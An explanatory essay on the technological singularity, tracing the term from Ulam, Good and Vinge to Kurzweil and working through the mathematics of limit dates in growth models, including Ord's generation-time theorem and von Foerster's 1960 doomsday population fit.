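# The technological singularity as a limit of accelerating progress, and how far anyone can predict past it

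## What "singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or is driven so largely by superhuman minds, that present ways of describing it fail. Two mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s, a novelist and an inventor popularized it from the 1980s on, and by 2026 the heads of AI companies were applying the word to the present. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July of that year that "we are now in the singularity", but also described the change as "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point. This is mathematically odd, since an exponential curve has no singular point. Such mixed usage is common. Some writers use "singularity" to mean an event that happens on a date, others mean a limit that ever faster progress approaches, and many mean both.

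### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term is recorded only in Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The wording is Ulam's, and he does not say which of them brought up the term, though later writers usually credit von Neumann.

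The sentence describes only the appearance of approaching a singularity. It does not mention anyone building a thinking machine, and it gives no date. The word "beyond" suggests a point that history might pass, so the sentence contains early forms of both later meanings, but it does not identify a cause.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied one in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes three steps:

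1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make. No one had built one by the end of the century. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) of an "explosion" once a machine is good enough to design its own successor. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument using two grades of machine. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++"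 is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His key premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as the first in print on the subject. The version people quote is a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA symposium. In that talk, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the technological creation of greater than human intelligence, which he described as "a point where our old models must be discarded". He saw four ways this could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve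 the human brain. Extrapolating from the steady improvement of computer hardware, he expected the event within thirty years. He admitted that enthusiasts had already been promising AI in thirty years for thirty years, so he also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence" of the singularity.

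The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a major topic, gives his date for the singularity as 2045. He bases this prediction on a "law of accelerating returns", by which each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next and so shortens the wait for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function, here the rate of progress, breaks down, usually because it has become infinite. But Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reports a stronger form of the law, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but this also gives a finite value for every year. The curve therefore doesn't break down in 2045 under either form of the law, so the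 date has to mark some level on the curve that Kurzweil considers high enough.

### Limits, series and asymptotes

In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., each term is half the one before. The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and after ten terms about 1.998. No total ever reaches 2, but the gap to 2 halves at every step, so the totals get as close to 2 as we like and stay that close. Mathematicians therefore call 2 the *limit* of the totals, and say that the series *converges* and has the sum 2. An endless list of steps can fit into a finite stretch, provided the steps shrink quickly enough.

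A *vertical asymptote* is a vertical line that a curve approaches but never touches as it rises without limit. For example, the quantity 1/(10 − t), where t is time in years, is 1 at year 9, 10 at year 9.9, and 100 at year 9.99. Its asymptote is at year 10, where the formula divides by zero and has no value. A quantity that doubles every year has no vertical asymptote. If it starts at 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty, and it has a definite value in every year after that.

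Chalmers illustrates what he calls the "speed explosion" with a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Since the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Computers reach 2 times the starting speed at year 2, 4 times at year 3, 8 times at year 3.5 and 16 times at year 3.75. These values fit the formula 4/(4 − t), which has a vertical asymptote at year 4. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics, as we know them, would stop the process somewhere. Yudkowsky has since marked the 1996 article obsolete.

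The same arithmetic shows a gap in Good's third step. A series of ever better machines does not amount to an explosion unless the gains stay large enough. If each machine designs a better one, but the gains are 10 points on some scale of intelligence, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, no machine in the endless series will ever be 20 points ahead of the first.

Vinge (2005), in slides that explain the choice of name, describes a mathematical singularity as "a place where some regularity property is lost". Some singularities are asymptotes, where a value becomes infinite, but others involve no infinity. For example, the V-shaped graph of a number's absolute value has a singularity at zero, where its height is 0 but its slope jumps from −1 to +1.

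Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" also has a technical meaning. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers approaches no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every complex value. Ulam may have meant only "fundamental" by "essential", but the technical meaning suggests a future that turns erratic rather than one that shoots upwards. He did have this branch of mathematics in mind, because on the next page he compares von Neumann's forecasts of world events to "a sort of analytic continuation", the extension of a function beyond the region where its values are known. Singular points are what obstruct such an extension. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never happened.

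### Singularities and horizons in black holes

In the equations of general relativity, matter that collapses into a black hole ends at a singularity, where its density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The *event horizon* is a separate surface some distance out from the singularity, and not even light can escape from inside it.

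In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) distinguishes the mathematical meaning of "singularity" from the physical one, and argues that writers on technology took the word from black holes rather than from mathematics. This is half right for Vinge, whose 2005 slides give both origins. It is hard to reconcile with Ulam's phrase "essential singularity", which is a mathematical term.

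Nothing has to become infinite at a black hole's horizon. A traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon, and reaches the singularity a finite time later. The horizon matters to those who stay outside because no information from inside can reach them. For the analogy to be useful, the claim that progress becomes infinite should correspond to the singularity, and the claim that people today cannot see past a certain date should correspond to the horizon. Vinge wrote of science fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future", which describes a horizon. A better term for it is *prediction horizon*, the point in the future past which a given observer can say little that is both specific and reliable.

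### Three claims under one name

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims within the idea of the singularity. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some time become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the best human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody now can know what comes after. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would stop talking past one another.

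Other authors have since sorted the claims in much the same way, under other labels.

| | Pace of change | Greater minds | Break or limit of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Sandberg | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence | Prediction horizon |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change | Intelligence Explosion | Event Horizon |
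| Eden | Acceleration | Superintelligence | Discontinuity |

The writers listed in the rows treat the columns differently. Sandberg, who credits Bostrom with the grouping, first collects nine meanings from the literature. One is the inflexion point, when growth is fastest and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of growing to infinity. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He also complains that critics hear the word "singularity", assume it must involve a mathematical infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

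Yudkowsky (2007) treats the columns as rival schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that humans can predict what smarter minds will do, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that those minds will not speed up the doubling, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

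Eden treats acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as parts of one definition, and holds that every careful account of a singularity in this century includes all three. This seems too tidy, because the sentence in Ulam's memorial that Eden takes as the canonical definition doesn't mention superintelligence. Eden's survey also includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he thinks machine minds would be one more step in a long cosmic series. Bostrom eventually gave up on the word "singularity". In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, he sets aside "the miscellaneous notions" the word is used for.

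### The event view and the limit view

The column for pace still mixes two kinds of rapid progress, both covered by the term "verticality". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. That tenfold speed-up would be startling to live through, but the pace would remain finite throughout. In the speed explosion, the steps come closer and closer together as a fixed date approaches.

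The singularity can also be understood as either an event or a limit. On the *event view*, which Vinge held, it happens at a particular time, such as when the first superhuman intelligence is created. (The name doesn't refer to event horizons.) On the *limit view*, it is the point on which a series of ever quicker advances converges, whether or not anyone ever reaches it. The plainest version of the limit view is what Chalmers calls the "very strict sense" of the term, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity at a point. Chalmers prefers a "core sense", which is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without an infinity, and which leaves open whether a limit exists.

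Two models in Sandberg's review show that either view can be true while the other is false. If human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale while machine intelligence starts at 20 and rises by 2 points a year, the machines draw level in year 40 and are ahead in year 41. The event has then taken place on a specific date, but progress has never accelerated. The machines gain 2 points every year, and a straight line does not converge on any date. Sandberg calls this "linear takeover" and expects that it would catch people off guard, since they pay little attention to differences between machines that are all far below human level.

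The economist Michael Kremer modelled a world in which larger populations contain more inventors, inventions raise output, and the extra output feeds more people at a fixed level of subsistence. In his equations, population grows at a rate proportional to its square, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the next 250, and the model's population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. No real population could follow the curve that far, but the model has a limit date even though it contains no intelligent machines and nobody in it is cleverer than people are today. The limit view therefore fits this world, while the event view does not. Vinge would not have called it a singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

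Evidence for one view does not automatically count for the other. If a machine more intelligent than any human appears by 2030, Vinge's forecast will have come true, but whether progress is converging on anything will still be an open question.

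## When ever faster steps add up to a limit date

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a speed explosion in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), eleven years before Yudkowsky described his. The cost of a given amount of computing was then halving about every four years, through the work of a few thousand scientists and engineers. Solomonoff supposed that machines as able as those people would join them. Once there were as many machines as people in this community, research would go twice as fast, and costs would halve in two years instead of four. The same budget would then buy more machines, and the halving time would shrink again.

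The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces the idea to the same series as the speed explosion, in which successive doublings of computer speed take 2, 1, 1/2, ... years. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2^n years have passed. Ten doublings, which make computers about a thousand times faster, finish a day and a half before the end of year 4. Twenty doublings, a factor of a million, finish two minutes before it, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into those two minutes. The end of year 4 is this model's *limit date*, which modellers often write as t*.

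Solomonoff's own model is less tidy, because people go on working alongside the machines and someone has to pay for the machines. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending, in units where R = 1 would buy, at starting prices, a machine community as large as the human one every year. Then

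dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The first equation adds to the community whatever the money buys. The second makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the number of researchers, and a = 0.1733 gives a doubling every four years for as long as c stays at 1. Combining them gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c² term, the community goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff puts that date at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (An exact solution puts each date about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the time to the limit date less than five times as long.

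In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled the speed of computers, V, as a function of the world's knowledge, W. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies speed, or V = e^W. If only people add to knowledge, at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If only computers add to it, at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, where time t starts out negative and V becomes infinite at t = 0. If both contribute, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0 but stays close to ordinary exponential growth for a long time. Five time units before the limit date, speed is less than 1% above what people alone would have achieved. If human effort alone doubles speed every two years, five units are about fourteen years.

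Moravec thought the assumption V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried progressively weaker assumptions, but the limit date remained even with V = W², where both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared only when he reached V = W, which gives exponential growth.

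### The growth equation

Economists write the same kind of feedback as

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is some measure of capability, k is a constant, and the exponent r fixes how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. With r = 1, A grows at the constant rate k. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and it has a finite value at every date.

With r = 2, the growth rate is kA, so it rises as A does. Dividing both sides of the equation by A² and adding up the changes from the start gives

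1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, or A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA₀). Setting A₀ = 1 and k = 1/4 gives 4/(4 − t), the curve of the speed explosion. Its graph is a hyperbola, which is why this is called *hyperbolic growth*.

Any exponent r above 1 produces a limit date, t* = 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the growth rate at the start. When g is 1 per year, the limit date is 1 year away for r = 2, 10 years away for r = 1.1 and 100 years away for r = 1.01. Moravec (2003) notes in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity recedes as the exponent approaches 1 but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

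In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) works through an invented case with r = 2. AI starts at a hundredth of human ability, doubles every 18 months under human engineers, and reaches human level after ten years. It then takes over the engineering, and the limit date follows 2.16 years later. Data from the first ten years would not reveal r because, as Kendiukhov points out, some choice of k will match that growth whatever law holds after the takeover.

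Why should r be above 1 at all? Ord takes the reasoning from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. But if the researchers are AI systems, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, then a fixed stock of computers can run a number of researchers proportional to A. This raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β. There is then a limit date whenever λ exceeds β, that is, when the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Ord notes that this models an explosion in efficiency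 or labour, but not an explosion in intelligence itself.

Progress need not follow a power of A. Let its speed be any function f(A) that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the driver's speed. The time for the whole climb is the sum of these pieces:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before t*, and Ord calls the growth *singular*. If the integral is infinite, A may still pass every level eventually, but there is no limit date. For f(A) = kA², the integral is 1/(kA₀), as before.

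*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test, called the Osgood criterion, to design safeguards. A cap on electrical power or data throughput rules out a limit date if it reduces f(A) enough to make the integral infinite.

### Faster than exponential, but with no limit date

Growth is *super-exponential* if its percentage rate keeps rising without bound. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth has a limit date, which makes it easy to assume that this holds in general. A counterexample is

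dA/dt = A ln A.

The percentage rate here is ln A, which rises without bound. But the time needed to climb from A₀ to A is ln ln A − ln ln A₀, which also grows without bound as A does, though extremely slowly. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3, and 27 million billion at time 4. It is finite at every date but passes 10^100 in fewer than six time units, so we can infer very little from the absence of a limit date about how much warning anyone would get.

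Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the limit date back, but multiplying by a further logarithm of the logarithm gives triple-exponential growth, which still has no limit date. One can keep adding such factors forever, each time getting closer to the boundary between growth with and without a limit date, but never crossing it.

Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word "singularity", preferred the A log A form, which has no singularity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, reported by Sandberg, he argued that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so its total value to n users grows as n log n. He found it hard to justify an exponent above 1, and he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

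In an earlier model, Kurzweil got double exponential growth by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially for reasons outside the model. Sandberg objects that knowledge would presumably help to produce those resources, and that any such feedback would create a limit date. The first point is fair, but not all such feedback creates a limit date. If resources rise only as the logarithm of knowledge, the growth rate is again A log A, which gives double exponential growth with no limit date.

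Ord thinks this form could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of others grew. He still thinks it requires narrow conditions, which any duplication of effort or exhaustion of easy ideas could break. If some measure of AI grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²). That curve has no limit date, though its first few months look like the start of hyperbolic growth. No measurement over a limited range can settle whether the integral is finite, because that depends on f(A) as A grows without bound, and fast stretches later can offset slow ones.

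### Progress that comes in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord's main result, from August 2026, starts from the fact that this process takes place in rounds. Someone has to train a model, or design and manufacture a chip, before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

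First suppose that every round takes one year. Each round adds a finite gain, however large, and only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so A is finite at every date. The rule f(A) = A², which gives a limit date in continuous time, now gives only double exponential growth. Even if each round adds e^A, which makes A grow as a tower of exponentials, there is no limit date.

Now let the generation times vary, and write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the successive rounds. Ord proves that a limit date exists if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

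- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter parts.
- The gains in A add up without bound. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are needed, and easily meeting one doesn't make up for failing the other. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and their gains can't add up to infinity. If the second fails, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, the generation times add up to a finite date, infinitely many rounds finish by then, and A passes every finite level before that date.

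Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048 in under two years, and the next value has more than 600 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, grows without bound, so there is no limit date. It grows so slowly that about 10^43 rounds fit into the first hundred years.

In the second case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, while the gains add up without bound, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time. Yet by year 99 A has gained only a little over 400 points, fewer than it gained in the first three rounds of the first case. A limit date is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress is at any earlier time.

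Singular growth thus depends much more on shortening the rounds than on enlarging the gains. Any minimum length for a round removes the limit date. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and the argument about one-year rounds applies again. In the series of doublings that take 2, 1, 1/2, ... years, a one-day minimum would first matter at the eleventh doubling. Speed would by then have risen 1,024-fold in just under four years. From there it would double every day, which is exponential growth with no limit date.

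Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time. Suppose each generation takes a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. But each generation still takes a year, so there is no limit date.

Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a new method of printing chips, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for rewriting the software that surrounds a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops improve too. He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that super-exponential growth without a limit date is the default. The theorem is secure, but this conclusion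 also depends on the empirical premise that generation times have a minimum, which seems hard to deny for anything involving factories or training runs.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) supports the point with a continuous model in which each improvement affects research only after a fixed delay. With any such delay, however short, there is no limit date, and growth is roughly double exponential.

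Their main model has no delay. Improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises with a power of current capability, so the average wait can shrink towards zero. Randomness does not change the threshold in this model. A is certain to become infinite at a finite date if the exponent in the growth equation is above 1, and otherwise it never does. But the date itself is random. If the waits between improvements average 2, 1, 1/2, ... years and vary as waits for random events do, the limit date averages 4 years from the start, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. After three improvements, the time left averages half a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 years, so the uncertainty is as large relative to the time left as it was at the start.

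If the exponent is also unknown and might be barely above 1, the average wait becomes infinite, even though the limit date is certain to be finite. Exponents near 1 put the date so far off that they make the average infinite, as in Moravec's receding singularity.

### How the limit date depends on the measure

All these models need a number for A, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence, and whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Progress in computer chess, for example, has been roughly linear in Elo ratings. Those ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential on that measure.

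Ord shows that switching between A and its logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, but it can't create or remove a limit date, because if either grows without bound by some date, so does the other. A change of scale can create or remove a limit date when one scale is unbounded and the other has an upper bound.

If an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and that share falls by one percentage point a year, its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks per failure, however, rises from 10 at the start to 20 after 5 years, 100 after 9 years and 1,000 after 9.9 years. It follows the hyperbola 100/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, and becomes infinite at year 10. The infinity is real on that scale, but it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

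Ord makes the point with *mean time between failures*, a standard engineering measure. He uses the physicists' term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale. The first equations for a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it.

The research organization METR tracks AI progress by a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Ord argues that this resembles a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the benchmark, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job or from few examples, and another system might handle much harder problems with far less computing power. A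 longer time horizon would not necessarily shorten the generation time either, since it measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Jafari and colleagues define a singularity as capability going to infinity, but measure capability by how far a system's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If that minimum is above zero and really is irreducible, their scale has an upper limit, so capability measured on it could not go to infinity under any growth law.

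### What the model implies at t* and after

The growth equation implies nothing about what happens after t*. The solution that starts at year 0 ends at year 4, and after that the formula 4/(4 − t) describes a separate curve, which is why putting in t = 5 gives a negative computing speed, −4. In Moravec's model with V = W², knowledge follows the tangent function, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, reappears at minus infinity, and climbs again, with another singularity every π units. Nobody treats these repeated singularities, or the periods of negative knowledge between them, as predictions.

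Modellers therefore read t* as a date before which the model must fail. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are losing their validity as they approach that point. His model's weak point was its assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. This had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in undiscovered successors was a faith based on past performance. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before his limit date. Kendiukhov similarly treats the infinity as marking a change of regime.

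Some economists have rejected such equations outright because they reach infinity. Sandberg describes one argument that a plausible law must not give infinite knowledge in finite time, nor have knowledge start from zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge A grows as dA/dt = kA^r, the first requirement excludes every r above 1 and the second every r below 1, which leaves only r = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simplified model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Exponential material growth could not hold for all time either, because the volume of space that anyone can reach grows only with the cube of time.

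Ord adds that a hyperbola may stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but at a level that is no lower. In the four-year series of doublings, a model that fails two minutes before t* has already correctly predicted a millionfold increase.

### Resistive terms and ceilings

In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford commented that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there are always such terms (quoted in full in Nielsen 1998, *Singularity*). He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any takeoff as t* approached.

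Whether Benford is right about the mathematics depends on how fast the resistance grows. Subtracting a drag of A/8 from the speed explosion, dA/dt = A²/4, halves the speed of progress at the start. But the drag grows in proportion to A, while the driving term grows with A², so the drag soon becomes insignificant. The limit date only moves from year 4 to about year 5.5. Resistance removes the limit date only if it catches up with the driving term at high levels of A.

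The term A³/4,000 does this. It is tiny at first but cancels the growth at A = 1,000, so A can't rise past that level. The table gives the year in which A, starting from 1, reaches various levels.

| Level of A | Without resistance | With a ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.600 | 3.609 |
| 100 | 3.960 | 3.979 |
| 500 | 3.992 | 4.020 |
| 990 | 3.996 | 4.042 |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | never |

The curve is now S-shaped and no longer goes to infinity, but it still surges. Most of the rise happens within a few weeks of year 4, so the limit date from the model without resistance is still a good estimate of when the surge happens. Benford's remark is a sound objection to infinite progress but only weakly counts against very rapid progress.

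Vinge replied that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He wondered what form the resistance would take, and suggested that some barriers that seem immovable might be misconceptions. Nielsen, himself a physicist, asked what would stop a superintelligence from getting around every resistive term, and pointed out that interruptions might be temporary.

A model of city growth in Sandberg's review shows how innovation could repeatedly lift the limits on growth. Large cities produce more per person, so in the equations they grow towards a limit date until resources run short and growth threatens to reverse. An innovation then lifts the constraint and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a bigger city, so the next innovation has to come sooner. If the innovations keep arriving on time, the cycles themselves converge on a limit date. Growth can therefore continue towards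 that date only if people can keep lifting the constraints at an ever faster rate.

Ord lists several kinds of ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The solar system has only one star to draw energy from. Silicon chips and neural networks may each reach their limits well below what physics allows, and training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. Progress could also stall much earlier because of flaws in the system that began it. Nothing in the equations requires an intelligence explosion to continue until it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions of one often assume that it would.

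Other limits would restrict the speed of progress instead of its final level. A cap on the amount of progress per year turns the curve into a straight line, and a cap on the percentage rate turns it into an exponential. Jafari and colleagues derive limits on the rate of improvement from power supply, data bandwidth and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a gigawatt could power at most about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second. This limit rules out unlimited speed at fixed power, but it is very high.

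### Phases of an explosion

Ord combines the minimum generation time with a maximum level of capability, and suggests that an explosion could go through several phases. In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work, generation times fall, and growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace. In phase 3, growth slows as capability approaches its maximum.

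An example with round numbers shows how phase 1 gives way to phase 2. Suppose the first round of phase 1 takes a year, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round doubles capability. If the rounds kept shortening forever, their times would add up to ten years, so the limit date would be year 10. But if no round can take less than a month, the shortening stops after 24 rounds, at about year 9.2, when capability has grown nearly 17 million-fold. After that, capability doubles every month until it nears its ceiling.

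Up to year 9.2, the record is identical to that of a process that converges on year 10. An observer could tell the two apart only by knowing about the floor. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

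## Whether the evidence points to a limit date

### A limit date that has passed

The best-known limit date drawn from real data was Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot obtained it in *Doomsday* (1960) by fitting a hyperbola to 24 independent estimates of the world's population, for dates from the time of Christ to 1958.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. That assumption gives an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people differ from flies because they communicate. They can form coalitions instead of merely competing, until humanity as a whole plays against nature as a single player, and a larger coalition may play better. The growth rate should then rise with the number of people, N:

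dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

This is the growth equation again, with an exponent above 1 for any positive k. The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes the exponent about 2.01, and gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left before the limit date. Roughly speaking, the population is 180 billion divided by the years remaining, and each doubling uses up half of those years. The limit date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

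The choice of 13 November was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who notes that it was von Foerster's birthday and that an error of five and a half years makes any particular day meaningless.

The table compares the formula, worked out for the middle of each year, with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
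|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

When the date passed last month, the population was a little over 8 billion. It had fallen below the curve in the mid-1990s. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its limit date, there were still slightly more people than the formula predicted.

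The growth rate stopped matching the formula much earlier than the total did. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2%, as birth rates began to fall, and by the mid-1970s it was below the required rate. But growth in the 1960s had put the population above the formula's prediction, and the prediction took about twenty years to catch up. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the model was still working long after the acceleration had ended. Exponential growth of 1.9% a year would also have taken the population from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 5.7 billion in 1994, so the formula's success over those years was weak evidence for hyperbolic growth.

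Cohen's claim that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children is true of the equation but not of the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady. By the paper's calculation, this would require halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, adds in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the paper's larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves.

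### The feedback behind the curve

A good fit does not show what causes the acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer, whose model of population and invention also has a limit date, looked for evidence of the cause. Using estimates that go back a million years, he found, according to Ord's summary, that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

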